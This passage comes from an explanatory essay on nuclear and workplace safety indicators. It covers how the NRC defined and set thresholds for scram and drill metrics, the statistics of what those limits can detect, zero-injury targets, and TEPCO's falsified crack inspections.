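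The NRC was more worried about who took part. Nothing required a site to rotate its staff, so the same small team could perform every year. A site could coach that team through "dress rehearsals" and score only the final performance. The NRC described this as a weakness in the definition but gave no example of a site doing it.

Its answer was a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real emergency in the last two years. This is Green at 80 per cent or above. The two indicators are linked, because a drill counts towards participation only if the site also includes its successes and failures in the performance score. A site therefore can't raise its participation figure with practice sessions that nobody scores.

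The industry objected that the new indicator measured activity rather than results, and penalised sites that had more emergency staff than the regulations required. Some NRC inspectors, by contrast, complained that 80 per cent was too generous to mean much.

Using both indicators still leaves some room for gaming. Suppose one experienced team handles 100 of a site's 120 opportunities and gets them all right, while everyone else shares the other 20 and fails half of them. The site scores 92 per cent for performance, and if enough people took part, both indicators are Green. Separate results for each team would reveal the problem.

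NEI (2019) quotes a rule that sites must count, at a minimum, their actual emergency declarations and formally evaluated exercises. The rule did not make clear what to report when a site declares an emergency and later retracts the declaration, so NEI (2019) proposed new guidance for those cases.

An indicator's score can depend heavily on which opportunities it counts. Another indicator measured the reliability of the sirens that warn people near a plant by the share that worked in scheduled tests. In its 2003 review, the NRC reported that a site could score above 94 per cent and stay Green even if its sirens were available less than 94 per cent of the time. Its solution was to have inspectors check availability.

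### Counting manual scrams

The scram indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, whether an operator triggers them by hand or an automatic system does, and more than three per 7,000 hours of operation takes a plant out of Green. The NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram* (2000) reports that some people in the industry warned that counting manual scrams could "send the wrong message" to managers and operators, since an operator who ought to shut the reactor down might hesitate.

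Suppose a pump fails and the water level starts to fall. If the operator scrams the reactor at once, the plant receives one count. If she waits and her colleagues restart the pump, it receives none. If they fail, the automatic system scrams the reactor and the plant still receives one count. Waiting can therefore lower the count but never raise it, although it makes the plant less safe.

Leaving out manual scrams would create a different problem, because operators who expected an automatic scram could keep it out of the count by pressing the button a moment earlier. A plant with very unreliable equipment might then report no scrams at all.

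The industry proposed a replacement indicator that did not mention manual or automatic scrams. It counted any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions if the reactor was shut down within 15 minutes of the start of the process, so most manual scrams would still have counted. The time limit might also have given operators a reason to shut down slowly.

The NRC tested the replacement for six months from October 2000 at 21 reactors whose owners had volunteered. According to the NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002), the old and new indicators counted the same eight scrams. The staff then checked the new definition against all 92 scrams the industry had reported in 2000 and found 13 that it would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have covered six of them, but the working group could not find one for the other seven.

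The NRC also concluded that the replacement did not resolve the concern about hesitation, and it kept the original indicator. That conclusion is reasonable given the wording, but the pilot could not test it. The NRC continued to grade the 21 reactors on the original indicator throughout the pilot, so their operators never worked under the new incentive. The pilot compared two ways of counting and did not measure how quickly operators pressed the button.

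The NRC's account of the dispute gives no example of an operator who hesitated because of the indicator. An auditor could look for one by measuring how long operators took to scram the reactor after a plant's procedures called for it. Longer delays at plants close to the White threshold would support the industry's warning.

The pilot produced clearer evidence about a related indicator, which counted scrams where the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. At past rates, the pilot reactors would have had about 2.4 of these events in six months. They reported two under a revised definition and none under the existing one, although the NRC thought both events should have counted under the existing definition too. The NRC adopted the revised definition of lost heat removal, and in 2007 replaced the indicator with one for "scrams with complications".

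That definition has also caused trouble. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for NEI, Riti (2026) says that four of the eight formal queries since 2022 concerned this indicator. Riti proposes abolishing it, arguing in part that the main scram indicator already counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic. In 2000, some in the industry had objected to including manual scrams. Without the second indicator, a plant that had one routine scram would have the same result as a plant that had a scram and also lost its water supply, though NRC inspectors would still follow up both events.

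A definition can sometimes exempt a precaution without hiding a failure. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2013 guideline did not count shutdowns that operators made ahead of an external threat, such as a tornado or a range fire near the power lines. This exemption is hard to abuse because anyone can check whether the threat existed.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can put these questions to any definition:

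- How many events fell just outside it? The answer might include power cuts of 19 per cent, or injuries that needed six adhesive strips.
- Would two people with the same records reach the same count? The auditor can give both of them a sample and compare the results.
- Who classifies doubtful events, and does that person gain from a low number?
- If the rate improved, did the number of failures fall, or did the number of opportunities grow? If it grew, who took part in the new ones?
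- Does a safe action ever score worse than a risky one? Operators are more likely to know than managers. An early NRC plan asked its inspectors to report unintended consequences of the indicators on feedback forms.
- What happens to the count while people argue about an event?
- Which exceptions have people added since the definition was new, and who asked for them? One NRC employee complained in 2011 that the guidance had become "like the tax code".

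## Setting a threshold and working out what it can detect

Once people agree on what an indicator counts, someone has to choose the value that triggers a response. If the limit is too tight, inspectors will visit good plants that had bad luck, and if it is too loose, they will miss plants that are declining. Anyone who knows how often the events normally happen can work out how often a limit will lead to each mistake.

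The NRC has published its reasons for each of its limits. It used several methods because it had good data for some indicators and almost none for others.

| Indicator | A plant leaves the Green band when | How the NRC chose the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | It has more than 3 per 7,000 hours | About 95% of plants had stayed within it |
| Unplanned power changes | It has more than 6 per 7,000 hours | Industry average plus one standard deviation |
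| Safety system performance | The calculated risk of core damage rises by more than one in a million per year | Risk models of each plant |
| Reactor coolant leakage | Leakage exceeds 50% of the legal limit | A share of the legal limit |
| Drill performance | Staff succeed at fewer than 90% of tasks | Average success rate minus one standard deviation, rounded up |
| Drill participation | Fewer than 80% of key staff have taken part | Agreement among experts |

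### Limits that most plants already meet

To set the threshold for scrams, the NRC used the highest value that each plant had recorded, which NEI supplied. It chose a round number that about 95 per cent of plants had never exceeded.

This is more lenient than it sounds, because the NRC used each plant's worst result. A plant with three scrams in one bad year and none in the others was counted as having three. In an ordinary year, far fewer than 5 per cent of the same plants would have exceeded the limit.

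The NRC had considered setting the limit at the average plus two standard deviations, but objected that a few poor performers can inflate the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. Suppose 19 of 20 plants have one scram each and the last has three. The limit would be about 2. If the last plant had nine scrams instead, the limit would rise to about 4.9, making it more lenient for every plant. The 95 per cent method gives a limit of one in both cases.

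If every plant had twice as many scrams, either method would double the limit. The NRC therefore also entered its limits into risk models, and found that being at the limit would add less than one in 100,000 per year to a plant's risk of core damage. This suggests that a plant just inside the Green band is not dangerous, but it does not show that the limit would reveal a decline early.

For unplanned power changes and safety system failures, the NRC set the limits at the industry average plus one standard deviation, despite its objection to a similar formula. If results follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of plants exceed such a limit, so it is stricter than one that only 5 per cent exceed. The NRC based the limits on data from July 1995 to June 1997. In March 2000, after plants had submitted more of their records, it lowered the limit for power changes from 8 to 6 and raised the limit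 for safety system failures at boiling-water reactors from 5 to 6.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), plants have performed better since 2000, so limits based on data from the 1990s are now further from normal performance. The scram limit has not changed.

### Limits from calculated risk

The boundaries of the Yellow and Red bands for scrams come from risk models. These models combine the ways equipment failures and human errors could damage a reactor's core to estimate the core damage frequency, in accidents per reactor per year.

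To find the boundaries, analysts raised the scram rate in the models and recorded how much the core damage frequency rose. The Yellow band begins where the increase reaches one in 100,000 per year, and the Red band begins at one in 10,000. As a simplified example, suppose one scram in a million leads to core damage. Ten extra scrams a year would then raise the core damage frequency by ten in a million, or one in 100,000, per year, where the Yellow band begins.

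The real models gave boundaries of 6 and 25 scrams per 7,000 hours. The NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators* page still listed both in August 2025. At 25 scrams, a reactor would shut down about once every 12 days of operation. Its owner and the NRC would surely have intervened long before then, so this indicator's Red limit has little practical use.

The one-in-100,000 figure is a policy choice. The NRC acknowledges that its rules contain no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk. It took the figure from its guidance on permanent changes to plants, which sets it as the largest increase in risk the NRC will accept.

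*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the criteria that different countries use. A common benchmark for a reactor's total core damage frequency is one in 100,000 per year, although the US objective is ten times looser. A plant that reaches the Yellow band has added as much risk as the common benchmark allows in total. South Korea rejects changes to a plant that add more than one in 100,000 per year, while Hungary allows no increase.

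The same number can also mean different things at different plants. An hour without one emergency generator matters more at a plant that has two than at a plant that has four. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) listed "one-size-fits-all" thresholds among the faults of the existing indicators for safety systems.

In 2006 the NRC replaced those indicators with an index that uses a risk model of each plant to estimate how much a safety system's failures and outages have added to the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC had tested the index at 20 reactors and found that at some plants it barely responded to failures. The NRC therefore added a backstop, so that a system with very poor results turns White even if its calculated risk stays low.

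### Legal limits and expert agreement

For the leakage and radioactivity of reactor coolant, the NRC based the thresholds on the legal limit, so the indicator turns White above half the limit and Yellow above the full limit. This rule is easy to apply, but the NRC notes that plants usually operate so far below the legal limits that they would rarely leave Green. If the law allows a leak of 10 gallons a minute and a plant normally leaks 0.2, the leak can reach 25 times its normal rate before the indicator changes.

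A regulator can also loosen a limit to fit what existing rules allow. In March 1999, before the oversight system came into general use, the NRC raised its limit on emergency power unavailability from 2.5 to 3.8 per cent of the time, because existing rules allowed outages of two weeks, which is 3.8 per cent of a year. A generator could then have been out of service for two weeks every year without the plant losing its Green rating. A year later, after reviewing plants' records, the NRC returned to 2.5 per cent.

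The NRC had no usable records of drill participation. Some sites kept their own, but they counted differently. NRC staff proposed 80 per cent and the industry accepted it. The NRC calls this limit "generous", but thought it was adequate because no regulation requires any particular person to take part in a drill. The limit may be too generous to mean anything, as some NRC inspectors complained. At a site with six emergency teams of equal size, one whole team could go two years without a drill and the site would still score 83 per cent.

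The NRC agreed to use the pilot programme and the first years of operation to see whether the limit needed to change, and the limit is still 80 per cent. Without data on normal participation, nobody could say how unusual a score of 80 per cent would be, although an expert's guess can turn out to be good.

### Why the NRC left room

The NRC chose loose limits partly because a plant's count varies by chance, so a tight limit would single out many plants that had only been unlucky. It also wanted operators to have a chance to correct problems themselves before it stepped in, and enough time to act before a plant became unsafe. It says that even a plant in the Red band would have some margin left before it posed an undue risk to the public.

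The NRC always meant the indicators to be used alongside inspections, which cover many things the indicators do not. It expected that some serious events would happen with little or no warning from the indicators.

The NRC tested several of its limits on past data. It tested the limit for the radioactive release indicator on 11 sites with a poor reputation for controlling releases and six with a good one. Four of the poor sites would have left Green, and none of the good ones. The limit would therefore have raised no false alarms but missed seven of the sites that most needed attention. The sample is small, and a site's reputation may be undeserved.

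The NRC also considered an indicator that counted how often safety systems started up in response to a problem. At the proposed limit, it identified only one plant. Lowering the limit by one event would have identified three plants on the NRC's watch list of poor performers and two average plants. The NRC dropped the indicator because its other indicators had already identified all five.

### Aviation's alert levels

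The NRC compares all plants with the same limit, but aviation regulators often compare an operator with its own past results. *Alert levels calculation*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, gives an example in which an indicator had values of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 from 2012 to 2015. The average was 3 and the standard deviation 0.5. The alert levels for 2016 are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, or 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

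This method suits operators whose normal rates differ, such as a small airline that serves mountain airports and a large one that flies long-haul routes. Its weakness is that an operator's bad results go into the next calculation. Suppose the rate in 2016 is 5.5, well above all three levels. The table shows the new levels if the operator then recalculates them from the latest four years.

| | Levels for 2016 | Levels for 2017 |
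|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| First alert level | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Second alert level | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Third alert level | 4.5 | 7.2 |

If the rate is 5.5 again in 2017, it exceeds only the first level. The operator is as unsafe as it was the year before, but its alert has dropped from severe to mild.

Bad years raise the limit by increasing both the average and the standard deviation. A good year can also raise it, by increasing the standard deviation. If the rate in 2016 had fallen to 1.5, the average for the next calculation would have dropped to 2.5, but the larger standard deviation would have raised the third level from 4.5 to 4.6.

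Steady deterioration is also hard to catch. If the rate rises by the same amount every year and the operator always sets the levels from the latest four years, the new rate will be above the second level every time but never above the third, however steep the rise, so an operator that waits for the third level will never respond. It could solve this by also investigating whenever the rate is above the second level two years in a row.

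The effect of an alert level depends heavily on how people interpret results below it. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual* (2025) tells operators that as long as the rate stays below the alert level, the number of events is "deemed to be acceptable" for that period. The guidance therefore uses a level meant to flag unusual results as the limit for acceptable ones. It also suggests recalculating the levels every year or two.

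The Tanzanian authority also asks operators to set a target for improvement, such as a rate 5 per cent lower than the previous year's average. This gives them a reason to do better than the alert level. But after a year at 5.5 the target would be 5.2, and an operator that used to average 3 could meet it easily. A better safeguard is to keep the original baseline until someone has explained the bad year. Operators also have some freedom over which indicators get an alert level, since ICAO does not require one for every indicator.

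### What the scram limit can detect

To find out how often a plant will pass a limit, an analyst needs to know how much its count varies by chance. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ is the average number of events in the period, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

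Take a reactor that runs for 7,000 hours a year and averages one scram every two years, so λ is 0.5. Its maintenance then deteriorates, and the average rises to two scrams a year. The reactor remains Green if it has three scrams or fewer. With λ = 2, the formula gives these probabilities:

- no scrams: 13.5 per cent
- one scram: 27.1 per cent
- two scrams: 27.1 per cent
- three scrams: 18.0 per cent

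The total is about 86 per cent, so the reactor will still pass in roughly six years out of seven, even though it now has four times as many scrams as before.

A tighter limit would catch more plants like this one, but would also penalise more healthy plants for bad luck.

| A plant turns White with | Chance for a healthy plant (average 0.5) | Chance for the worse plant (average 2) |
|---|---|---|
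| More than 3 scrams | 0.2% | 14% |
| More than 2 scrams | 1.4% | 32% |
| More than 1 scram | 9% | 59% |

In an industry with 100 healthy reactors, the strictest of these limits would produce about nine false alarms a year, while the NRC's actual limit would produce one every five or six years. The limit in the middle row looks like a reasonable compromise, with one or two false alarms a year and more than twice the chance of catching the worse plant that the NRC's limit has. Whether it is worth using depends on the cost of an unnecessary inspection and the harm a missed decline could do.

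These figures depend on the assumed averages and on the reactor running for exactly 7,000 hours, which is 80 per cent of a year. If it ran for 8,400 hours at the same rate per hour, it would average more scrams a year and would pass in about 78 per cent of years. Scrams with a common cause, such as a faulty valve that nobody has repaired properly, also tend to cluster, which the formula does not allow for.

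The limit detects larger declines more reliably. A plant that averages six scrams per 7,000 hours would still have a 15 per cent chance of reporting Green, even though the modelled added risk at that rate is one in 100,000.

Checking over several years also makes detection more likely. If the worse plant continues to average two scrams a year, it has a 46 per cent chance of passing five years in a row. The NRC updates the indicator every quarter, which gives it a few more chances to notice the problem.

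Counting over a longer period can also detect a decline without raising many false alarms. With a limit of four scrams in three years, the healthy plant would exceed the limit about 2 per cent of the time and the worse plant about 71 per cent. But by then the worse plant would have been running in poor condition for three years.

In 2000 the NRC moved in the other direction with its indicator of workers' radiation exposure. It shortened the period from three years to one and lowered the Green limit from five events to two. The new rule responds sooner to a sudden run of events, but it allows a higher steady rate. A plant with exactly two events every year would have turned White under the old rule, with six events in three years, but stays Green indefinitely under the new one.

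### What the drill limit can detect

The Green limit for drill performance, 90 per cent, came from inspectors' reports on emergency exercises between 1994 and 1997. The NRC estimated that each exercise had included ten tasks, or about 1,410 in all, and it found 51 failures, which gave a success rate of about 96 per cent. It assumed that staff had succeeded at every task for which inspectors had not reported a problem. If inspectors missed some failures, the real success rate was lower.

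The NRC then took the square root of the average success rate, 9.7 percentage points, as the standard deviation. Subtracting this from the average gave about 87 per cent, which it rounded up to 90. It admitted that the method was not rigorous. For example, the result depends on whether one writes the success rate as a percentage or a decimal. The square root of 96 is about 9.8, but the square root of 0.96 is 0.98, or 98 percentage points, which would put the limit below zero.

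When each task can only succeed or fail, the usual starting point is the binomial formula. If the chance of failure is p and there are n independent tasks, the standard deviation of the percentage score is:

100 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The NRC expected a typical site to have about 60 tasks a year, or 120 over the two years that the indicator covers. With p = 0.036 and n = 120, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points. The 90 per cent limit is therefore nearly four standard deviations below the average, although the NRC had intended it to be one standard deviation below.

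A site with 120 tasks leaves Green when it has 13 or more failures. At the normal failure rate it would average about four, and the chance of 13 or more is less than one in a thousand. If the rate doubled, the site would average about nine failures and would leave Green only about one time in ten. The rate would have to triple for the site to have a slightly better than even chance of leaving Green. These figures assume that the site has not diluted its failures with extra drills.

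With a limit of 93 per cent, a site whose failure rate had doubled would leave Green about half the time, and a normal site would leave it about 3 per cent of the time.

The binomial figure is probably too small, because tasks in the same drill are not independent. A team that misjudges the severity of an emergency may then send the wrong notification and recommend the wrong protection. Sites also differ in skill. Both effects make scores vary more than the formula predicts, so the NRC had a reason to leave a margin of more than 1.7 points. But the real spread would have to be almost six times the binomial value to justify 9.7. The NRC could have tested this by calculating each site's score and measuring how much the scores differed.

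When the NRC applied the indicator to data from 70 plants, the plants it picked out were generally those whose emergency preparedness already seemed to be getting worse. This rough check suggests that the limit can identify serious declines, which is consistent with the calculation.

### What a count of zero can show

A count of zero seems to leave nothing to calculate, but it still puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose a type of valve has passed n tests without a failure, and the chance of failure in each test is p. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this record, one can look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

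(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If there have been no events in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of an event is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 tests without a failure, the valves could still fail about 5 per cent of the time. It takes 300 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 per cent.

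The company with ten plants and a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk at each would have 100 plant-years of experience after a decade without a major accident. The upper bound on the risk would be 3 per cent per plant per year, 30 times the true figure. To show from experience alone that a reactor's core damage frequency is below one in 100,000 per year, the industry would need 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 3,000 years to accumulate that much experience, so regulators rely on models.

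The same reasoning works for injuries. If a site has had none, the upper bound is three injuries in the hours worked so far. Multiplying by 200,000 turns this into a recordable injury rate:

upper bound = 600,000 ÷ hours worked

A site with no injuries in 50,000 hours could have an underlying injury rate as high as 12. A larger site with nine injuries in three million hours has a recorded rate of 0.6, and the upper bound on its underlying rate, calculated the same way, is only about 1. Ranking the sites by recorded rate would put the small one first, although there is much better evidence that the large one is safe.

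The rule also works only if people recorded every event. If a supervisor kept one injury out of the log, the site's true count is one, and the bound is wrong.

### How many hours an injury rate needs

Companies often report their injury rates to one or two decimal places. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) asked how many hours of work would justify this precision. TRIR stands for total recordable incident rate, another name for the recordable injury rate.

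Suppose a company works 200,000 hours a year and its true rate is one injury per 200,000 hours. By the Poisson formula, it will have no injuries in 37 per cent of years, one in 37 per cent, two in 18 per cent and three in 6 per cent. Its reported rate can move between 0 and 3 with no change in its safety, and it will meet a target of zero by luck in more than a third of years.

For a company that recorded one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. This is the range of underlying rates that fit the record reasonably well. If the company records two injuries the next year, the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29. The two years are statistically indistinguishable, though managers may worry that the rate has doubled.

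Narrowing the interval takes many more hours of work, because chance variation relative to the count shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. To place a rate of 1.0 between 0.95 and 1.05, a company would need about 1,500 injuries, which at that rate means about 300 million hours, or a year's work for 150,000 full-time employees. Reporting the rate to a second decimal place would require an interval ten times narrower, and so a hundred times as many hours, or 30 billion.

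Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In one of Hallowell and colleagues' examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and a company with 24 injuries in six million hours has a rate of 0.8. Even if both had the same underlying rate, chance would give the first company at least seven of the 31 injuries about one time in seven, so the difference gives a client little reason to prefer the second.

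They also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten member companies of a construction safety research group. They report that the injury rate is 96 to 98 per cent random, and that past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. A contractor's rate over the last year or two would then be little help in predicting the rate on its next project.

This part of the work is less convincing than the calculations. Hallowell and colleagues say the data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require the ten companies to have more than 100 million full-time employees between them. A total in the billions would be more plausible. They explain "96 to 98 per cent random" by saying that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, but a model can often miss the exact rate even when some companies are consistently safer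 than others. The Poisson calculations do not depend on these records, so these problems do not affect the figure of 300 million hours.

The paper's title also claims more than its numbers support. A company needs 300 million hours to report its injury rate to one decimal place, but it can learn something from the rate with far fewer. In Hallowell and colleagues' table, a rate of 1 over a million hours has an interval of 0.43 to 2.34, and a rate of 5 has an interval of 3.39 to 7.38. The intervals do not overlap, so a company with 500 employees can tell after one year that its rate is closer to 1 than to 5. It cannot tell whether a fall from 1.4 to 1.0, which is two fewer injuries, was an improvement or luck.

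## Deciding whether the target should be zero

A small company can go a year without injuries by luck, but a large one almost never has an injury-free year. Companies of both sizes still set a target of zero.

The word "zero" can refer to three different policies. As a long-term aim, zero means that a company will keep reducing harm and will not accept any injury as normal, but the aim has no deadline to miss. As a numerical target, zero means that a site fails if it has a single injury that year. Zero tolerance is a rule about individual events or defects, such as a requirement to repair every crack, however small.

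Companies often blur these policies. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, describes slogans such as "Mission Zero" and "Target Zero" on the hoardings of large contractors. Sherratt studied the programmes' websites, reports and signs, talked to site managers and workers, and found zero used as both a philosophy and a target. A director may therefore mean the slogan as an aim while a site supervisor takes it as a number to reach by the end of the year. Such programmes may make some workers more committed to safety, but others may lose interest because they think zero is impossible in a dangerous industry.

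### The case for zero

In *Vision Zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) define the idea as the assumption that all accidents, harm and work-related diseases are preventable. They call putting it into practice "a process - rather than a target", so they are defending the long-term aim. The assumption can help people learn, because a manager who instead expects a few accidents a year may put the latest down to bad luck and not look for a preventable cause.

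There is also a moral argument for a target of zero. Great Britain had 25 construction worker deaths in 2025/26, a record low. The Building Safety Group, a British industry body, wrote afterwards that zero harm must remain the goal for every construction company. A target of 20 deaths for the following year would sound like permission for 20 people to die.

The evidence that the aim reduces accidents is weaker. *The case for research into the zero accident vision* (2013) reports that more than 280 companies belonged to Finland's Zero Accident Forum, and that members' safety improved significantly over time. They were already much safer than the national average when they joined. If they had joined after a lucky year, their results would tend to get worse afterwards, so the improvement is probably not just luck. But companies that volunteer to join may already be spending more on safety, and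 might have improved anyway.

Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning*, studied 27 European companies that had adopted the zero accident vision and concluded that it can inspire new ways of improving safety. The study included no companies without the vision, so it cannot show how similar companies do without it.

### The case against a zero target

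Burnham (2015), the safety director of a US contractor, writes that business leaders turn the aim of zero injuries into a target by reasoning that a company that can go one day without an injury can go 365. But a site with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each day without an injury has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through a whole year without one.

Burnham also argues that a target motivates people only if it has a reasonable chance of being met, and cites a management writer who puts the minimum at 50 per cent. A company with an underlying rate of one injury per 200,000 hours worked has at least that chance of a year without injuries only if it has no more than about 70 full-time employees. With 1,000 employees it would expect ten injuries, and its chance of having none would be about one in 22,000. A company of that size that reports zero either is far safer than that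 rate implies or has not recorded every injury.

Critics of zero targets, including the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argue among other things that the targets encourage people to hide injuries. Suppose a worker cuts his hand in March, at a site with no injuries so far that year. If the target is zero, recording the cut means the site has failed for the year, so the supervisor has far more reason to keep it out of the log than under a limit of five, which one injury would not exceed.

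Once a site has recorded one injury, it has missed a yearly target of zero, so the target gives it no further reason to hide or prevent other injuries. Burnham cites psychological research on a "what the hell effect", in which people who have missed a goal let their efforts slip. He relies on general studies of motivation rather than results from companies with zero targets, so the size of the effect on a building site is uncertain.

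Auditors can look for this pattern. If a site has three injuries at random times in a year, the first will come at the end of March on average. If the first recorded injury at many sites comes late in the year and others quickly follow, the sites may have hidden earlier ones.

Another objection is that a zero target draws attention to trivial harm. Minor injuries are the most common kind, so reaching zero requires a site to spend much of its effort on them. Kunz quotes a description of an organisation that had almost no minor incidents while "the definition of acceptable engineering risk had been eroding under their noses". The Deepwater Horizon's good injury record gave similarly little warning of the blowout.

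A zero target can also remove the differences between plants' figures, as with the ten plants that all reported no leaks. And it holds people responsible for things they cannot control. Burnham gives the example of an employee who is waiting at a red light and is hurt when a texting driver hits their car from behind. The texting driver could have prevented the accident, but neither the employee nor the employer could.

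A company can accept these objections and still regard every injury as unacceptable. If it had 20 injuries one year, it can set a limit of 16 for the next while aiming for zero in the long run. The limit would be a forecast of what better safeguards can achieve, although managers would have to explain this to their workers.

### Serious accidents at British contractors

In *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) tested whether companies with zero policies have fewer serious accidents. They used HSE's accident data from 2011/12 to 2014/15 for 20 of the largest construction companies by turnover, and read the companies' websites to decide which had adopted some form of zero policy.

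The table shows their figures as reported in Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020). "Major" was the legal category for serious non-fatal injuries, such as most broken bones, until the reporting rules changed in 2013 and "specified" replaced it.

| | Companies with a zero policy | Companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
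| Major or specified injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and serious injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that working under a zero policy appears to make a serious accident slightly more likely, and called this a possible "zero paradox". They advised caution about the result, but thought it supported the large companies that were abandoning such policies.

The difference could be due to chance. Based on the rounded rates of 7 and 6, the zero group's rate was 17 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher. Rounding adds uncertainty, because the unrounded rates could differ by anything from almost nothing to about 36 per cent. Serious injuries also tend to concentrate in particular companies, which would widen the interval further.

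The difference in deaths looks more striking, but there were only four deaths, all in the zero group. The rates imply that this group had about 58 per cent of the turnover. If deaths were equally likely per pound of turnover in both groups, all four would fall in the zero group by chance about one time in nine.

Turnover is also a poor measure of exposure. A contractor that fits expensive equipment in hospitals can earn as much as one that digs tunnels, with far fewer hours of dangerous work. The study would have been more convincing if it had measured exposure by hours worked and adjusted for the type of construction.

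Incomplete reporting also makes the comparison less reliable. A study of patients at a Liverpool emergency department, summarised by HSE, found that employers had reported only 30 per cent of the injuries they should have. If companies with zero policies hid more of their injuries, their true rate would be even worse than the comparison suggests, but if they had better reporting systems, the difference between the groups might disappear. Death counts are less affected because deaths are much harder to hide.

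The study therefore provides little evidence that zero policies cause serious accidents. It is evidence against the claim that these policies greatly reduce them, because companies that adopted zero should then have had a clearly lower rate than the others, unless their work was more dangerous.

### The objection about Laing O'Rourke

Neucom, a British accident investigation firm, published the main objection. Sherratt and Dainty did not name the companies, but Neucom worked out that Laing O'Rourke, a large contractor, should have been among them and that three of the four people who died were probably its workers. Those three died in separate accidents in November 2013, July 2014 and October 2014.

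Laing O'Rourke's board had signed up to a programme called Mission Zero, so the company would have been counted in the zero group. Neucom doubts that many of the company's sites implemented the programme. John Green, Laing O'Rourke's safety director, rejected the approach. He argued in SHP Online, a British safety magazine, that construction's rate of deaths and serious injuries had not fallen for 15 years, and that low rates of minor accidents did not correlate with major hazards. Neucom also quotes the safety director of another large contractor, who called that contractor's version of zero harm "a form of window dressing for clients".

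Neucom would move the three deaths to the other group, leaving one death among companies with zero policies and three among those without. This appears to be the only published reanalysis, and it changes only the count of deaths. Moving just those deaths would barely affect the overall rates, which would be about 6.9 and 6.1 per £1 billion. Moving the whole company could change the rates more, but Neucom does not give the company's injuries and turnover, which are needed to calculate this.

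Neucom is right that a website cannot show what happens on a building site. It also points out that inspectors and a judge blamed two of the deaths on basic failures, such as poor supervision and unsafe work practices. The study could not separate the effects of a zero policy from those of ordinary bad management.

But the regrouping is also flawed, because Neucom looked for evidence of poor practice at the company where three people had died and did not examine the other 19 in the same way. If researchers treat a company's accidents as evidence that it did not really practise zero, and so remove it from the zero group, the policy will look good whatever its effects.

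Which group Laing O'Rourke belongs in also depends on what the reader wants to know. A board considering a zero policy needs to know what happens to companies that adopt one, including those that do it badly, so it should include Laing O'Rourke in the zero group. Someone who wants to know whether a sincere programme works should leave it out, but would then need site visits to check the sincerity of every other company as well.

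### TEPCO's cracked reactors

Zero tolerance of defects has a better-documented history in the nuclear industry. In July 2000 a former employee of an inspection contractor told the Japanese government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records. The regulator made the matter public in August 2002. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004) dates the falsifications at three nuclear power stations to the late 1980s and the 1990s.

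The regulator and TEPCO examined 29 suspected cases. TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) found misconduct in 16. Nine of the 16 involved the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel inside the reactor vessel and directs the flow of water.

TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* describes several ways of hiding or misreporting cracks. Several inspection reports mentioned cracks in the English version but left them out of the Japanese one. At one reactor, staff repaired a cracked pipe with clamps and painted the clamps black to hide them. At another, staff used a metal plate to hide cracks in an old shroud from government inspectors. In several other cases, staff reported a crack but gave a false date for its discovery.

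TEPCO's staff mainly wanted to finish inspections on time and restart the reactors. TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* explains why they feared that reporting a crack would cause delays. It was unclear which problems they had to report, and the regulator could take a long time to approve a new repair method. The technical standards for operating plants were also based on the standards in force when the plants were commissioned.

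That last rule came close to zero tolerance. Steel can crack in service, but the rules gave engineers no recognised way to show that a part with a small crack was still strong enough. They had to repair or replace the part, or persuade the regulator to accept it, case by case. Staff came to believe they did not need to report problems that did not affect safety, and then altered records to avoid arguments about whether they should have reported them.

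The Japanese government partly accepted this explanation. Its 2004 report lists a "lack of formulated acceptance criteria of cracks" among the regulator's failings, along with unclear rules for companies' inspections and weak penalties. The government's admission is more persuasive than TEPCO's account, because TEPCO had an interest in blaming the rules, while the government was criticizing rules it had an interest in defending.

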